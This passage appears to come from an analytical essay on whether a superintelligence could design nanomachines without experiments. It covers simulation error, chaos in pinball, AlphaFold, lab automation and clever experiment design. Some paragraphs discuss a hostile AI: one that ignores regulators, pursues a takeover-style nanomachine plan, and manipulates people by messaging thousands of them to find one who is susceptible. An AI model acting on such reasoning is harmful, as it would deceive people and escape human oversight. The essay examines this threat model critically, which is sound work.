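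The other route is simulation. Quantum physics in principle covers everything that matters in a nanomachine, but the computation needed for an exact calculation grows very rapidly as electrons are added, so chemists use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks how densely electrons fill each point in space instead of every electron's relation to every other. One reader argued that such methods already do well, that AI is improving them, and that a superintelligence might skip decades of progress. It could test its methods against data already on the internet, such as the heating curve of water.

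A reaction's speed depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to cross, so a small error in the calculated barrier can make the predicted speed very wrong. Approximate methods often get the barrier wrong by 10 kilojoules per mole, about 3 per cent of the strength of a bond between two carbon atoms. At room temperature, that makes the predicted speed wrong more than fiftyfold. A machine whose parts had to react in a particular order could easily fail because of such an error.

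A designer can sometimes make the error harmless by choosing reactions whose barriers differ so much that the error can't change their order. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, makes a similar point about bridges in *Radical Abundance*. Engineers built them long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them, and they still leave a margin for what they don't know. But Drexler also notes that nobody calculates the strength of a particular steel. Engineers look it up in a table or pull a sample apart in a machine.

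Both sides can accept that once somebody has measured a few dependable parts, calculation can do most of the remaining work, so most of the experiments come at the beginning. The post's writer thinks this early stage would take years and need the help of leading human laboratories, so people could delay it if they wanted to. His main opponent in the discussion wouldn't bet at even odds on whether a superintelligence could manage with no experiments of its own, but if forced to, he would bet that it could.

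### When thinking is no longer the slow part

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast minds would sometimes wait for results. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also on the book's website, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, and no car can cut it below an hour. Likewise, if a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one of waiting for tests, instant thinking reduces it to one year. If half the project is waiting, it still takes five years. In that case, thinking 10,000 times faster than people, which they consider likely, saves hardly any more time than thinking 100 times faster.

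A clever system would therefore try to shorten the wait, and they list several ways. It could find the answer in old data or look for a quicker test. It could run many unreliable tests at once, or a few complicated ones whose results a slower mind could not interpret. It could build something that does the experiments faster, such as a bacterium that takes instructions by radio. Or it could skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

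The Global Positioning System is their example of the last of these. Its engineers weren't sure that the satellites' clocks needed a correction for relativity, so they designed them to run with or without it. The precaution was cheap and the question was important, since uncorrected clocks gain about 38 millionths of a second a day, long enough for light to travel 11 km. But this was a single yes-or-no question, and twenty such questions have over a million possible combinations of answers. A designer can cover them with twenty switches if the questions are separate, but not if the answer to one changes what the others mean.

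Yudkowsky and Soares's other historical examples are mixed. The Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under budget because researchers kept improving their methods, and most of the genome was mapped in the last two years. The project still took thirteen years. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, without any harm to science, because Mercury's orbit had already confirmed it. The wait until the 1919 eclipse was eight years only if we count from 1911, when Einstein was predicting half the correct bending of light. An astronomer with a clear sky during the 1912 eclipse would have refuted that prediction. The finished theory waited three and a half years, and their argument is good for that period.

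Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), takes a position between Kelly's and theirs. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, borrows a question from economists, who ask what an extra worker adds when something else is in short supply. An air force without enough planes gains nothing from more pilots. He lists what may run short when intelligence doesn't:

- The outside world has its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
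- Some questions lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow things down.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei thinks most of these limits loosen with time, because an intelligent system can build the accelerator or invent a test in a dish that replaces a test in mice. He guesses that many more talented researchers could speed up biology's most important discoveries at least tenfold. The history of the gene-editing tool CRISPR supports his view, because biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of his essay thought even Amodei was too cautious, and asked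 how anyone could be confident that there was no way round most of his bottlenecks.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, according to Prospect. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. Hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because they kept meeting unusual situations on the road. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows invention.

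This is strong evidence about products that have to be safe. It is weaker evidence about a hostile system, which wouldn't need a regulator's approval or care whether its failed attempts hurt someone. Of Amodei's five limits, the fourth, constraints from humans, would restrain such a system least. The other four would apply to it as much as to anyone else.

### A game of pinball

One of those limits can be calculated. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so even knowing its rules perfectly doesn't help for long. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research project AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this to argue that some abilities have a low ceiling however intelligent an AI is. In their standard example, detailed weather forecasts for more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than the average weather for that time of year.

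Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out a simpler case. Three round disks sit near the top of a pinball table, and the ball bounces between them without friction. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between disks are 5 cm. Suppose two balls start side by side, a tiny distance d apart, and hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, the surfaces they hit differ in direction by d/2 radians, with d in centimetres. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of d to each other. After 5 cm they are 5d apart. Every bounce multiplies the distance between the balls by at least five.

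Suppose we know the ball's starting position to within 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom. After 11 bounces the error is 5 mm. After 12 it is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
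| 1 millionth of a millimetre | 11 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of ten million in precision but by only ten bounces. Predicting each further bounce requires knowing the starting position five times as precisely, which takes about 2.3 more bits. Doubling a superintelligence's computing power would not let it predict any more bounces.

Heninger overstates the case in saying that quantum mechanics forbids a more precise starting position than this. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle would allow an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ m, small enough to predict some 22 bounces. But heat at room temperature makes the ball drift by about 10⁻¹¹ m between bounces, which limits the forecast to 13 or 14. The exact number changes, but the limit is still very low.

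### Steering what nobody can predict

Heninger explains that good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the disks. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* concluded from this that intelligence is less about predicting everything than about pushing events towards the outcomes one wants.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes the same reply with a double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic, yet shaking it at a high frequency holds it upright. The post also argues that people make plans that work in the same chaotic world, so chaos could stop a superintelligence from outdoing us only if we had already found nearly all the order there is to find. Drexler's example is a water pipe, where nobody can predict the turbulence but water still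 comes out of the tap.

Control requires observation, however. If a player could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it back on course, the error would never grow beyond five times the error of one measurement, and the game could go on forever. Control engineers have proved that if errors grow fivefold at each step, the controller has to take in at least 2.3 bits per step. These are the same 2.3 bits as before, but now they arrive during the game and don't have to be known at the start. A system that can watch and intervene can therefore do what a system with only a few initial observations can't, however well it reasons.

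Heninger and Johnson suspect that human behaviour is partly chaotic, which would make people harder to manipulate. It would probably hinder a manipulator who had to script a whole conversation in advance, but one who can adjust to each reply would find it easier. A manipulator who can write to many people doesn't need to predict how any particular person will respond. If one person in a thousand would fall for a story, sending it to 5,000 people gives a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

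### Protein folding as a test case

Atoms in a warm liquid also move chaotically, yet most proteins work. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds up in water. Each copy folds along its own unpredictable path, but the copies usually end in the same shape because almost all the paths lead downhill in energy to it. The shape may therefore be predictable even though the motion isn't.

In 2008, it was an open question whether anyone could predict how proteins fold. In a comment on the nanobot post, Yudkowsky recalls people telling him then that even a superintelligence was unlikely to solve the problem, which he had thought was the hardest step in his plan. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could find special proteins whose folding is easy to predict, not that it could do this for natural proteins in general. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is nothing like a superintelligence,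 solved much of the general problem. He concludes that the reasoning now used against nanomachines would have ruled out AlphaFold.

DeepMind predicted the shapes of proteins without simulating the weak forces inside them step by step. Sceptics in 2008 could have made a good case that those forces were too complicated for such predictions to work, and they would have been wrong. DeepMind also got a great deal out of its data, publishing predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, more than a thousand for every measured structure it had learned from.

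But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured structures, which biologists had collected over half a century, mostly by growing crystals and shining X-rays through them. It also compared each protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together as species diverge, they probably touch in the folded shape, so these comparisons in effect drew on the results of many natural experiments. AlphaFold is therefore poor evidence that folding can be solved by thought and simulation, as the humans in the story do. Yudkowsky describes its method as "a kind of brute statistical force" applied to an existing database.

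No such archive exists for machines of a kind nobody has built. The post's writer adds that proteins are made from a small set of well-understood links, which simplifies the problem, and that knowing a protein's shape doesn't reveal what it does. Another reader pointed to AlphaFold's low-confidence regions, such as long loops, and to its weakness at predicting how proteins fold together.

Designing new proteins may be a better guide to the nanomachine plan, because the designer can choose easy cases, as Yudkowsky proposed. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported on AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that stick to a chosen target. In laboratory tests, between 9 and 88 per cent of its designs worked, depending on the target. At 88 per cent, two attempts will almost certainly include a success. At 9 per cent, a nine-in-ten chance of success takes about 25 attempts, but a laboratory can test them all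 in the same week. Prediction had already removed the need for most trials, and the rest could run side by side. But sticking to a target is much simpler than copying itself, and a machine of many parts needs all of them to work together.

### Proofs and laboratory work

If the need for experiments limits how fast AI advances, AI should advance fastest in fields that need none, and mathematics is the clearest case. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a second program for geometry, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finished one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The check covers only the statement as written in Lean, so someone still has to confirm that this statement means what the mathematician intended. Olympiad problems also have known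 solutions, which makes them easier than open questions.

A model can try a proof, see it fail and try again in seconds, and a failed attempt wastes only computation. But an idea about a new molecule has to be tested in a laboratory before anyone knows whether it is right.

It can also be hard to say who made a discovery. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a group of biologists replies that it had studied the enzyme for years and shared its findings with the model. If the group's account is right, the model built on years of other people's bench work, much as AlphaFold did. That could still be a real contribution, since interpreting other people's data is part of science, but it would be poor evidence that reasoning had replaced the experiments.

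Even when software plans the experiments and robots carry them out, slow chemical reactions can hold up the work. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, which mixes powders, bakes them, examines the result with X-rays and plans the next recipe. In 17 days it tried about 350 recipes, or some 20 a day, and the team reported making 41 of the 58 materials it had aimed for. Slow reactions were behind 11 of the 17 failures, and a faster planner wouldn't have helped the powders react. Other chemists later argued that the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns and that none of the materials was new, so checking the results turned out to be a bottleneck as well.

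In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a trial in which GPT-5 looked for a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. Robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell by 40 per cent. The work took six rounds, averaging about 6,000 mixtures each, because the model needed the results of one round to plan the next. Each round lasted as long as the robots needed to dispense the liquids and the reactions needed to run, and people still had to prepare and load the chemicals. The team tuned the mixture on a single well-known protein, so the trial does not show how well it would work for others.

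### Choosing the next experiment

Robots can add experiments to a round fairly cheaply, but they can't do much to reduce the number of rounds. Better reasoning can reduce that number by identifying experiments that rule out more possibilities.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and a test takes a week. For a test with a chance p of succeeding, and no errors, the expected information is

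−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If one of 1,000 compounds works, testing a single compound has a 0.001 chance of finding it and gives about 0.011 bits on average, because the answer is almost always no. A mixture of 500 compounds has a one-half chance of containing it, so testing the mixture gives a full bit. Identifying the compound takes just under ten bits, so ten tests are enough if each one tests a mixture of half the remaining candidates.

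The tests can also run at the same time. Suppose the compounds are numbered from 0 to 999 and each number is written in binary, which takes ten digits. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. After a week, each mixture that kills the bacterium shows a 1 in the right compound's number, and each mixture that doesn't shows a 0.

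| Method | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One compound at a time | about 500 on average | about 10 years |
| Half of the remaining compounds each week | 10 | 10 weeks |
| Ten coded mixtures at once | 10 | 1 week |
| Every compound separately, all at once | 1,000 | 1 week |

The experimenter with the coded mixtures knows no more about bacteria than the one who tests compounds one at a time, so the whole ten-year gain comes from thinking about the design. Yudkowsky and Soares have this sort of thing in mind when they describe tests with tangled results, and a superintelligence would presumably find much less obvious schemes. Today's models still need to improve at designing experiments, since in altered-world tests they often kept taking measurements that couldn't settle the question.

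The saving in tests is smaller in a real laboratory. If one result in ten is wrong, each test gives only 0.53 bits, and the experimenter needs at least 19 tests. Compounds in a mixture may also cancel each other out, or there may be two that work, or none. A one-day test that gives 0.3 bits provides more information per day than a week-long test that gives a full bit, as long as somebody can repeat it on fresh samples.

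Good design can't shorten the test itself. If the question is whether a compound makes mice live longer, testing the ten mixtures will take two to three years, the lifespan of a mouse. A researcher could instead spend a few weeks testing for an early sign in the blood that predicts lifespan, but somebody must first have followed some mice to the end of their lives to show that the sign can be trusted.
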